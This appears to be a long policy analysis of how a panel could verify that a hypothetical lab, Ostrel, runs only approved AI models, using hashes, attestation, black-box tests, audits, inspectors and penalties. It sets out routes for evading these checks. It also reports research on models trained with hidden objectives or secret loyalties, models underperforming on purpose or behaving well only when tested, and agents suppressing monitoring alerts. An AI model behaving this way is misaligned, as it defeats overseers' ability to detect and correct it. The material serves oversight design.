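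If Ostrel's leaders had decided in January to keep Ostrel-4R secret, they would have had to explain the 7.3% of the quarter's chip-hours used to train it, on top of the usual gaps. They could have called the training a series of failed experiments, but the assessors would have asked for the job logs and the failed models' register entries. They could have labelled the chip-hours as customer use and risked a random check. Or they could have trained the model on a partner's chips and relied on the partner to give the panel a false statement.

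The February fine-tune for the government would have been much easier to hide. It used only 0.37% of the quarter's chip-hours, well within the ledger's error. The panel would probably have found it only if the assessors noticed an unregistered model in Ostrel's storage or access records, or if someone who had worked on it told them.

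## Checking that the model in use is the approved one

A complete register shows which models Ostrel has made, but a server could still be running the wrong one. Suppose the panel has approved a version of the February fine-tune, with most of the refusals restored, for 25 analysts in the government office. In April the panel wants to know whether the analysts are using that version or the first draft, which refuses much less. Both have the same product name, run on the same chips and answer most questions identically.

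### The approved manifest

Engineers can identify each file by its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the contents. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. If someone alters a single weight or comma, the result is completely different, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The approved manifest can therefore be a short document that lists the hash of every file and setting the panel approved. For Ostrel-4, the approval in December would go like this:

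1. Ostrel's engineers copy everything that will go live into a test environment. This includes the compressed weights, the system prompt, the filters, the tools and permissions, the routing and retrieval rules, and the software that assembles the text the model receives.
2. The panel tests this copy. Its assessor then hashes every file with the panel's own software, so Ostrel can't supply hashes of different files.
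3. The assessor lists the hashes in the manifest, with the product's name, permitted users and expiry date.
4. Ostrel and the panel each sign the manifest with a private digital key. The panel keeps its key off Ostrel's machines.
5. Ostrel enters the signed manifest in a log that it can add to but can't quietly edit.

Software companies already do much of this. *Sentry* (2025) describes how Sigstore, a framework for signing software, hashes a file, signs the hash and records the signature in a log that anyone checking the file can consult. *Atlas* (2025) applies this approach to machine learning, with a log that holds the known-good hashes of models and a signed record of each change to them. Requiring two signatures also has a precedent. According to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026), the top level of SLSA, a security standard for building software, includes review by two parties.

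In a simple version of such a log, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If Ostrel changed December's entry, its hash would no longer match the one stored in January's entry. Ostrel could recalculate the hashes in every later entry to hide this, so the panel and at least one outsider should keep their own copies of the latest hash.

In mid-March an assessor picks one of the servers behind the public assistant and compares its files with the manifest. She finds this:

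| Item | Hash in the manifest | Hash on the server |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 7c1e…a904 | 7c1e…a904 |
| Filters | 91b7…e02c | 91b7…e02c |
| System prompt | 3f90…17bd | d26a…85c1 |

The prompt has changed. Wording edits need only a record, so she looks for one in the log and finds none. She then reads the prompt and finds the new paragraph about Ostrel's chief executive.

Many prompts contain details that differ between conversations, such as the date, so the manifest should list the hashes of the prompt's template and of the code that fills it in. Including the code matters because the harmful change to Grok in July 2025 came through this kind of code.

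Hashing a one-terabyte model at 2 gigabytes a second takes more than eight minutes, which is fast enough for a few random checks a month. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes the usual methods, which run on ordinary processors, as too slow to repeat at every stage of a large model's life, and proposes using AI chips instead.

### Compressed copies

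The manifest has to cover the files that run. A signature on the original weights doesn't protect the compressed copy that customers use. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded collections of models on Hugging Face in GGUF, a popular format for compressed models. Of the 198 they could assess, none recorded enough for an outsider to recreate the compressed file exactly from the original, mainly because the format has no field for the software environment used to compress the model.

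Even so, Liu and Tsai recreated seven of eight compressed files from four of the collections bit for bit, after supplying two missing details: a compiler setting and the exact compression recipe. A lab that compresses its own models could record these details from the start. Ostrel's manifest should therefore list the original weights, the recipe, any calibration data, the software and its settings, and the hash of the compressed file.

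If the assessor can recreate the compressed file from weights the panel has studied, she knows nobody altered the model during compression. If she gets slightly different bytes, she has to judge whether the difference is harmless. Liu and Tsai found that a statistical test could detect tampering spread evenly through the weights if there was enough of it, but the test missed a targeted edit to one part of the model. An exact match doesn't help if someone designed the original weights to misbehave only after compression, so the panel still has to test the compressed copy.

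### Hardware attestation

When the assessor checked the server in March, she relied on Ostrel's software to report the hashes, and it could have returned the December hashes while the server ran something else. Having the lab sign each answer doesn't solve this. *Measuring and signing fairness as performance under multiple stakeholder distributions* (2022) proposed using a model's hash to sign its predictions, but acknowledged that a provider could use one model for the signatures and another for the predictions.

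Some processors and AI chips can run software in a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose memory the machine's operator can't read or alter. When the software starts, the hardware measures it and signs the measurement with a key that the manufacturer vouches for, a process called attestation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports tests of a system in which an Intel processor and Nvidia's B200 chips each produce a signed report, and someone elsewhere can check both reports before trusting the machine.

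The signed measurement covers the software loaded at launch, so the panel has to make sure this software checks everything else. At Ostrel, this software could be a small loading program whose code the panel has read. The program would hash the weights, prompt and settings, compare them with the manifest, and start the model only if everything matched. It would also have to block changes while the model was running, or an engineer could swap the prompt after the check.

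The same hardware can link the panel's test results to a particular model. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a method in which the auditor and the lab load the model, the test code and the questions into a protected environment, run the tests there, and publish signed results in a public registry. The lab never sees the questions, and the auditor can't copy the weights. The prototype used versions of Meta's Llama-3.1.

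The loss of speed used to be a strong objection to all this. By 2026, Asad and Grunseid could run a 229-billion-weight model under protection and lose only about 1.5% of its speed on four chips and about 3% on eight. Without the right software settings, the loss was often 30% to 40%. Training on eight chips slowed by 10% to 13%. If Ostrel used 95 million chip-hours a quarter to serve customers, at $2 an hour, a 3% loss would cost about $5.7 million a quarter and a 35% loss about $66 million. The panel should therefore expect Ostrel to complain about the cost until its engineers fix the settings.

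Asad and Grunseid's *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) tested an older Nvidia chip and also found a fairly stable loss of speed, though the larger of its two models reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in showing a small slowdown. They used a single server, so their results don't show the slowdown for a model spread over several servers or for a training run on thousands of chips. They also assumed that the security works and measured only the loss of speed.

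A keyholder who relies on attestation still has to trust several parties. *PAL\*M* (2026), a proposal for attesting properties of large models, assumes that Intel's and Nvidia's hardware works as described, and does not cover physical attacks. Such attacks are practical, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two published in 2025, in which someone with access to a machine attaches a device to its memory and extracts secrets from the protected area. Both exploit the way current hardware encrypts memory, which can't be fixed without changing the hardware.

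*TEE Anchor* notes that machines in tightly guarded data centres are harder to attack in this way. That helps a customer who is worried about thieves, but the guards at Ostrel's own data centre work for the company the panel is checking. Attestation gives much better evidence when a cloud company owns the building and has no reason to help Ostrel cheat. In Ostrel's own buildings, the panel would need tamper-evident seals on the machines and surprise visits to check them.

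### One matching machine

Even perfect attestation proves only that the machine the panel checked is running the approved model. It gives no information about any other machine.

Ostrel's 100,000 chips make 12,500 servers of eight chips each. If 1% of the servers ran an unapproved version, an assessor who checked 300 at random would have a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one. If the chief executive had a private copy on a single server, the chance of finding it would be 2.4% (300 in 12,500).

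The panel can do better if every server that runs a covered model has to send an attestation each time it starts. The panel could then compare the number of attestations with the chip count in the compute ledger. If Ostrel has 12,500 servers and 11,900 send attestations, the other 600 should be doing contained research, undergoing repairs or running something other than a covered model. Assessors can look for a private copy by visiting some of those 600 instead of sampling the whole data centre.

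Customers can do some of the checking. The government office's software could send a question only after verifying proof that the server is running the approved version. That would protect the analysts on every request without the panel doing anything. It wouldn't help with a server that only Ostrel's leaders use, because they have no reason to insist on the check.

### Comparing answers from outside

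The panel can also check a service without access to its machines, by asking it questions and comparing the answers with those of a reference copy. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) tested whether two sets of answers could have come from the same model by counting how many characters or word fragments differed between them. With 25 prompts, about 10 answers to each and a 5% false-alarm rate, the median chance of detecting compression or hidden watermarks was 77.4%. They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 each. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had published.

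Newer methods need far fewer words. Some services return the model's probability for each likely next word fragment along with its answer, which gives a tester much more information. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the letter "x", asks for one fragment in reply, and compares the average probabilities over ten such requests with those from ten earlier ones. The test's AUC, the chance that it rates a changed model as more different than an unchanged one, was 0.915 overall, where 0.5 would be guessing. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Checking a service every hour would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, but only 23% of the services in the study return these probabilities.

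*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that doesn't need the probabilities. It uses short prompts for which the model's two most likely next words are almost exactly tied. Normally the service returns each word some of the time, but even a tiny change to the weights tends to break the tie, so that only one appears. With five prompts and three answers to each, the test scored 0.9 overall and 0.87 for a single step of fine-tuning. Over 23 days, it found lasting changes at 8 of 53 commercial services. One provider's public changelog confirmed that it had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model.

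These two tests are best at showing that something changed on a particular day. They can't show what changed or whether it matters, and new chips or server software can also trigger them. The panel could take a sample right after checking the public assistant against the manifest, repeat the test every hour, and compare the date of each alarm with the log. An alarm with no log entry near it would be a good reason to check a server.

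The tests would miss a change that affected few users. A lab could, for example, send one request in ten to a different model. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a method for detecting this, which uses a copy of the approved model to measure how unlikely each answer is. Ordinary differences in settings make all the answers somewhat more or less likely, whereas a substitute model produces a few very unlikely ones. The method adjusts for the overall shift and then counts the outliers.

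With 200 requests, *API-TAIL* wrongly flagged each of 26 services that had made no substitution at most 6.9% of the time. When a substitute model answered 10% of requests, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test cases. The older tests that the paper adapted, including Gao and colleagues', had no chance of detecting a 10% substitution under the same conditions. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) had reported good results for one of them when a provider replaced the whole model.

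*API-TAIL* has two weaknesses as a check for an approval rule. It did worst at detecting close relatives of the expected model, which would include the derivatives a lab would be tempted to swap in. In one realistic case, it missed the previous release of the same model even when that release answered 10% of 400 requests. It also deliberately ignores changes to temperature (how randomly the model picks its words) and the default system prompt, because honest companies make them all the time. So it could have cleared the public assistant in March even though the prompt contained the new paragraph about the chief executive.

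### Public and internal services

These tests work well on public services because anyone can buy access, and the lab can't easily arrange special answers for a tester it can't pick out from ordinary customers. But a request for a one-word reply to the letter "x", sent every hour from the same account, would be easy to spot, so the panel should use several accounts and mix in ordinary questions.

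The panel also needs something to compare the answers with. *API-TAIL* and Gao and colleagues could use published weights, but Ostrel's weights are secret. The panel could keep a sealed reference copy on protected hardware, or rely on the change tests, which need only the service's earlier answers.

The panel can't buy access to an internal model through a public service, so it would need accounts on Ostrel's internal systems. These should look like ordinary staff accounts, or Ostrel could give the panel the approved version of Ostrel-4R and give researchers a different one.

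With help from inside, the panel can also check past answers. In *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), the provider uses a random seed, a number that fixes the random choices the model makes when picking words. A checker with the same weights and seed can rerun the model over the recorded answer and see which words it would have chosen. When the provider was honest, more than 98% of the word fragments matched exactly. When the provider had secretly compressed the model to 4 bits per weight, 300 fragments were almost always enough to detect it. Smaller differences took more text to detect, especially when the provider and the checker used different chips.

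Ostrel could keep the seeds and answers for a random sample of its researchers' requests, and an assessor could replay some of them on the approved version of Ostrel-4R. But because Ostrel keeps the records, it could give researchers answers from a different model, then run the same questions through the approved one and file those answers instead. Staff accounts make this riskier for Ostrel, because an assessor can use one to ask a question, save the answer, and later compare it with Ostrel's record of the conversation.

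### Auditing a change before approving it

The checks so far compare a model with the one the panel approved. They help little if the approved model has something hidden in it, so the panel also needs to know how much its own review can find.

Anthropic tested this in 2025, when Samuel Marks and colleagues had some people train a model with a hidden objective and had other teams, with different levels of access, try to find it. According to *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026), the teams had to uncover 52 biases connected with the way training had rewarded the model, and not every team succeeded, even after tens of researcher-hours. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that techniques for examining the model's internal workings could recover the objective, but that simply asking the model about it never worked under realistic conditions.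 In another exercise that Kocher and colleagues describe, auditors examined five models, two of which deliberately did badly on some tasks, and classified only one of the five correctly.

Tests with only a few teams and models can't give a reliable success rate. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test with 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or loyalty to a particular country, and not to confess to it. An automated auditor, run by a small Claude model, questioned each one and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

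With ordinary chat access, one of the auditor's ten guesses was right 35.5% of the time. The best extra tool, which used a second model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that look inside the model did less well, and one that tried to steer the model towards honesty cut the success rate to 22.3%. With the best tool, the auditor found more than 80% of the behaviours that researchers had planted by training models on documents, but far fewer of those planted through example conversations. A leader who wanted to hide something would choose the method that is harder to detect, so the overall figures are probably too optimistic for that case, though a stronger auditing model might do better.

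Lamerton and Roger tested the kind of change that matters most here by fine-tuning models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights to have a narrow secret loyalty. The models encouraged users who already held extreme views to take harmful action that would benefit one politician. They did this about 70% of the time under the intended conditions and almost never otherwise. Lamerton and Roger tried to detect the loyalty with five standard questioning techniques, using each 30 times. The techniques found nothing when the auditor didn't know which politician the models favoured, even if the auditor knew what kind of user triggered the behaviour.

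When the auditor knew the politician's name, the best technique worked in 17% of attempts, or about five in 30. One verified success is enough to stop an approval. A panel can also guess likely names, and could test Ostrel's models for loyalty to the chief executive, the largest shareholders and the governments that buy from Ostrel. But in models whose training data included a larger share of harmless conversations, the best result was 3%, or one success in 30. A model that only slanted its advice in someone's favour would also be much harder to recognise than one that encouraged violence.

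Reading the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had an AI model rate samples of the data for suspicious content, and it picked out planted examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though it raised more false alarms as they became rarer. The panel should therefore ask for the data along with the model. Because Ostrel could hand over a copy with the suspicious examples removed, an assessor should sometimes repeat the fine-tune from the submitted data and compare the results, as the panel already does for pre-approved recipes.

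### Comparing a model with its parent

For a fine-tune, the panel also has the model from before the change. Kocher and colleagues run both models on the same ordinary web pages and record which words the fine-tuned one is more likely to predict. For example, a model fine-tuned on documents about baking may give "cake" a higher probability even on a page about something else. Words whose probability rises on many pages suggest what the training was about. On a model with many planted biases, this method found words related to about a third of them, though the researchers weren't looking for any in particular.

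The comparison can also mislead. In one test, *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compared a model with a version trained to assume that its user was a woman. Neither of the two methods it tried detected this assumption. Both correctly reported that the new version's answers were shorter and less detailed, but that was only a side effect of the training. A reviewer with that report might have approved the model as slightly worse and otherwise harmless. The same methods did identify the problem in a model trained to give harmful advice.

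Auditors do best when they can combine these sources. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) gave automated auditors the training data and the model from before and after fine-tuning. The auditors caught 50% of malicious fine-tunes and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones. At those rates, if one of Ostrel's 360 derivatives a year were malicious, the panel could easily manage the four or so false alarms, but it would have a 50% chance of missing the malicious one.

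### How many tests find a rare behaviour

If a model misbehaves on a fraction *p* of prompts, the chance of seeing this at least once in *n* independent tests is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a behaviour that appears on one prompt in 10,000, the chances are as follows.

| Number of tests | Chance of seeing it at least once |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |
| 100,000 | More than 99.99% |

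If 30,000 tests find no instance of the behaviour, the panel can be about 95% confident that it appears on fewer than one prompt in 10,000. Even a rate below that may be too high. If a public assistant handled 10 million prompts a day, a behaviour that appeared on one prompt in 20,000 would occur about 500 times a day, and 30,000 tests would have a 22% chance of missing it.

Someone also has to check the answers, usually with another AI model. In Lamerton and Roger's study, the AI judge disagreed with a human on 5 of 50 conversations, and each time it had reported misbehaviour that wasn't there. Even if a judge made this mistake only 1% of the time, 30,000 tests would produce about 300 false reports for the panel's staff to read.

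The formula assumes that the test prompts resemble the ones the model will get in use. Suppose the trigger appears in one real prompt in 10,000 but only one test prompt in a million. The chance of seeing the behaviour in 30,000 tests then falls from 95% to about 3%. If the trigger is a secret phrase that no tester would think of, the chance is close to zero, however many tests the panel runs.

A tester who guesses the right situation needs few attempts. Lamerton and Roger's models misbehaved about 70% of the time under the right conditions, so three attempts would reveal the loyalty about 97% of the time. The panel should therefore spend part of its budget testing a wide range of specific suspicions instead of only adding general questions.

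A capable model may also detect a test and behave well until it is over. The formula would then give a false sense of security, because all 30,000 results would describe how the model behaves when tested. Test prompts taken from real conversations with the approved product, with customers' details removed, are harder to recognise and closer to real use. They can't rule the problem out, so the panel should keep sampling a model's real answers after approving it.

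### Ostrel's four changes under these checks

Four more paragraphs would put these checks in Ostrel's clause:

27. For each approved configuration, Ostrel and the panel must sign a manifest with the hash of every file and setting that paragraph 13 covers, including compressed copies and a record of how Ostrel made them. Ostrel must enter it, and every later change, in a log of which the panel and an outside body keep copies.
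28. Every server that runs a covered model outside contained research must check its files against a current manifest and send the panel an attestation each time it starts. Ostrel must account for every server that sends none.
29. The panel may test any Ostrel service without identifying itself. For internal services, Ostrel must provide accounts that look like those of its staff, and must keep a random sample of answers, with their seeds, for replay.
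30. A request for consent to a derivative must include its training data and access to the model before and after the change. The panel must be able to run its tests where Ostrel can't see the questions.

The checks would add different things for each of Ostrel's four changes.

| Change | Manifest and attestation | Comparison of answers | Audit before approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ostrel-4R, for internal use | Shows whether declared servers run the approved version | Needs staff accounts or replayed records | May find a hidden objective, if Ostrel submits the model |
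| Fine-tune for the government | Lets the office refuse any other version | The office could run the tests; outsiders have no access | Stronger, because the panel has the data and the parent model |
| Paragraph about the chief executive | Shows the changed prompt at once | May miss it, because some tests ignore prompts | Little needed, since an expert can read the paragraph |
| Ostrel-4.1 as a minor update | Shows that the weights changed | Probably dates the change to within a day | Must cover all ten changes together |

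Manifests are especially useful when a lab calls a change minor. Ostrel-4.1 has a different hash from Ostrel-4, whatever Ostrel's leaders call the change, so the log must contain either a consent or a classifier's form to explain the difference. If it contains neither, the assessor can order Ostrel to restore the approved version without first deciding whether the change was important.

The checks are weakest for a model that Ostrel never submits. If the chief executive had his own copy of Ostrel-4R on one server, the panel would have no manifest to compare it with and no service to query. The best lead would be a server that was on the list of chips but had never sent an attestation. Until someone inspected that server, Ostrel could claim it was under repair.

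## Inspectors, staff reports and penalties

When a server never sends attestations, an inspector has to visit it to find out whether it is really under repair. The inspector also needs a reason to pick that server out of 600, and the best reason would be a tip from the engineer who set it up. Finding a private copy of Ostrel-4R there helps only if the panel can make Ostrel stop using it.

People also matter because AI agents can tamper with the records. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), California's attorney general pointed to OpenAI's October report that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. METR argued that month that labs should protect the tools they use to observe agents as security-critical infrastructure, according to its *Updates*. An inspector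 who checks a server in person doesn't depend on those tools.

### Evaluators inside the labs

The embedded evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI brought in during autumn 2026 are today's closest equivalent to inspectors. Before then, outside groups mostly tested models shortly before release, often in a hurry. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology, agreed to examine OpenAI's Astra in five business days but got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

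Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, in mid-September. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide, Anthropic said embedded evaluators would have access similar to an employee's, so they could observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys models.

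In October, Anthropic gave METR that kind of access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic described its other partnerships as early-stage, with more limited access and publication rights, so Accenture seems to have started with less than the September announcement suggested.

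OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do.

| Lab and evaluator | What the evaluator examines | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Accenture | Models' abilities, resistance to attack and behaviour | Less than METR, while the partnership is at an early stage |
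| Anthropic, METR | Risks, incidents and company practices, using most internal systems | Its findings, without approval but subject to redactions |
| OpenAI, Apollo Research | Whether selected models, some unreleased, could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would catch them | Reports to follow |
| OpenAI, METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Reports to follow |
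| OpenAI, Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment after post-training | Reports to follow |
| OpenAI, Goodfire | Models during training, to find and fix faults | Its discoveries, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

OpenAI's evaluators can get access to intermediate versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. This access includes unreleased models and covers much of what Ostrel's panel would ask for. But none of these accounts mentions an evaluator with the power to stop a training run, internal use of a model or a release. Evaluators influence a lab mainly through what they publish.

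Anthropic doesn't let METR see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the design of the network). An evaluator can work around not seeing the architecture, but a keyholder can't. Paragraph 24 allows Ostrel's panel to repeat a stretch of training, which it couldn't do without knowing the model's design. A new design may also be the change that most needs approval, because it can make a model's reasoning harder for people to follow.

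Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier lab and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Firms like his may benefit if labs hire more auditors, but his argument is fair. Even Ostrel's panel, which had a narrower job, could check only about one in four derivatives a month with two technical staff.

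### Who pays and who redacts

Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies were already business partners. In December 2025 they announced a joint business group, which NPR describes as promoting Anthropic's tools to other businesses. Tom's Guide reports that several evaluators said in an open letter that nobody embedded in a lab should also do major business with it. Accenture would not meet that standard. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets similar criteria on paper. It lists independence among the things evaluators need and rules out holding equity in the company they evaluate.

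Nonprofits also have ties to the labs, but weaker ones. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens, according to METR's *Featured Research*. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, METR acknowledged that such access gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the labs. It also said that it shares a research centre with some lab staff and that some people involved in the evaluation had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that expert evaluators will probably have met the people they assess. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so an evaluator can find substantial funding without charging the labs.

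Control over publication has caused more conflict than payment. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared trade secrets would leak. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic later became more open. Under the October terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question those redactions without revealing the withheld information. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report, still needs approval to publish.

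The first results under these terms appear in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR stated its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know what kinds are missing. But METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which readers can't judge without seeing it. An approval rule needs two separate terms, one giving the keyholder access to everything and one limiting what it may make public.

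The White House accord of September 2026 does little to strengthen these arrangements. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, but NPR reports that the accord is voluntary. Neither NPR's nor Anthropic's description of the clause mentions a veto for the auditor, and the companies still choose their auditors. OpenAI has said that its November agreements support its commitments under the accord, and a consulting firm that also sells the lab's products could presumably satisfy the clause too. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies can almost dictate terms to evaluators, and that changing this would require a legal mandate.

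### What staff can report, and to whom

Staff may know about unlisted projects, which evaluators would not see unless the lab gave them access. Suppose 20 people at Ostrel know about a secret model, and each has a 5% chance of telling the panel within a year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one tells the panel is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). If fear of dismissal cuts each person's chance to 1%, that figure falls to 18%. Colleagues influence each other, so the real figures would differ, but small changes in how safe people feel can make a report much more or less likely. If only three people know, at 5% each, the chance is 14%, and a lab where AI agents do most of the engineering may not need to tell more than three.

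California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against "covered employees", the staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It protects them when they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal channel for reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue.

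The protection has three gaps for an approval rule. A data-centre technician who notices an unregistered server is probably not a covered employee. The list of recipients doesn't include a private panel or METR. And a paragraph that shields the chief executive from criticism almost certainly wouldn't count as a catastrophic risk. A broader California law, Labor Code section 1102.5, protects any employee who tells the government or a manager about a suspected violation of law, but breaking a contract with a panel usually isn't a violation of law.

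Kwon and Casper found no whistleblower protections in New York's RAISE Act in January 2026, and the amendments completed that spring appear to have added none. Staff there would rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law. It protects employees and many contractors who tell a supervisor or public body about suspected lawbreaking or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. In the EU, Article 87 of the AI Act extends the general whistleblower directive, which covers contractors, to reports of breaches of the Act.

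The NRC's rules for nuclear plants are closer to what a keyholder needs. They protect employees of contractors and subcontractors as well as the operator's own staff, and they cover reports made directly to the licensing regulator. Under an approval rule, the equivalent would be a report directly to the panel.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute in autumn 2026 shows that contact with outsiders can become a reason, or an alleged reason, for dismissal. On 1 October OpenAI said it had fired three people for mishandling sensitive information. AFP's *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* reports that the violations included work with an external evaluation organisation. The three were Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety.

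The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account of how OpenAI came to fire three researchers. On 1 September, a news site reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with an outside safety researcher. The company fired all three about a week later.

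Balesni says investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, as the suspected leaker. METR had hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help investigate the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for that investigation. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to the news site, and the three researchers say they never shared any outside the company.

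Two of the three connect their dismissal to this outside contact. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally he was fired because of how he communicated with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his post, in which he added that "talking to METR was my job." KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had asked OpenAI to remove her access, had opened a sensitive message by mistake and had reported it at once.

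OpenAI rejects this version. Its research leaders said an investigation had uncovered "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" the three had published, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said the company had never fired anyone for raising safety concerns. OpenAI also told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman told the Journal that Signal wasn't an approved channel, but that using it wasn't the only reason for the firings.

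The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, and the three say they never received a written explanation. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they said they had coordinated their outside communication with board members and senior executives. They also urged OpenAI not to use the firings as a pretext for pulling back from work with outside evaluators. OpenAI hasn't done so thus far, and it signed its agreement with METR about six weeks later. But Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties, and he wants companies to set clear rules for contact with auditors.

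Clear rules would protect the lab as well. OpenAI has real secrets, and disappearing messages leave no record that could clear an honest employee or expose a leaker. If the panel ran an approved, encrypted channel for Ostrel's staff, they would have no reason to use Signal. Ostrel's contract would also need to give advance permission for reports to the panel, because US trade-secret law gives immunity to people who confidentially report suspected lawbreaking to a government official or a lawyer, but not to a private panel.

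### Fines

A private panel that finds a bypass can withdraw its consent, publish what it found and sue for breach of contract. It can't fine Ostrel unless the contract sets a sum in advance. Governments can impose fines, but only for breaches of their own laws.

| Law | Largest fine | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Breaching the duties for such models, or refusing the Commission information or access |
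| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Failing to publish or report, making false statements, or breaking the company's own safety framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Failing to file required reports, or making false statements |

The European Commission can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but that power concerns models on the market and is hard to apply to internal use.

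None of these laws penalises a lab for going around a private keyholder, but a drafter can use SB 53 to get a similar result. If Ostrel wrote the panel's approval rule into its published safety framework, breaking the rule would violate the framework, and the attorney general could seek a penalty. Covered employees could also safely report the breach. Ostrel could later remove the rule by publishing the change and its reasons, so its contract with the panel should forbid removing it.

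The state fines are far too small to deter a large lab. Suppose that skipping the panel lets Ostrel launch a month early and earn an extra $50 million, and the chance of getting caught is 25%. The penalty would have to exceed $200 million to make skipping the panel unprofitable on average, but SB 53's maximum for one violation is $1 million. The EU's maximum for a lab with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million, which is large enough, although regulators rarely impose the maximum.

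Executives may worry more about personal penalties. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a US chief executive who wilfully certifies a false financial report faces up to 20 years in prison. A contract can't create a crime, but it can require Ostrel's chief executive to sign the model register every quarter, so that he couldn't claim someone else forgot to list his private copy.

### California's suit against OpenAI

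California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges in his suit over the Hugging Face breach that OpenAI developed models unsafely and misled people about it. The suit isn't about a lab avoiding a keyholder's approval, and none of its claims depends on the powers of the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee.

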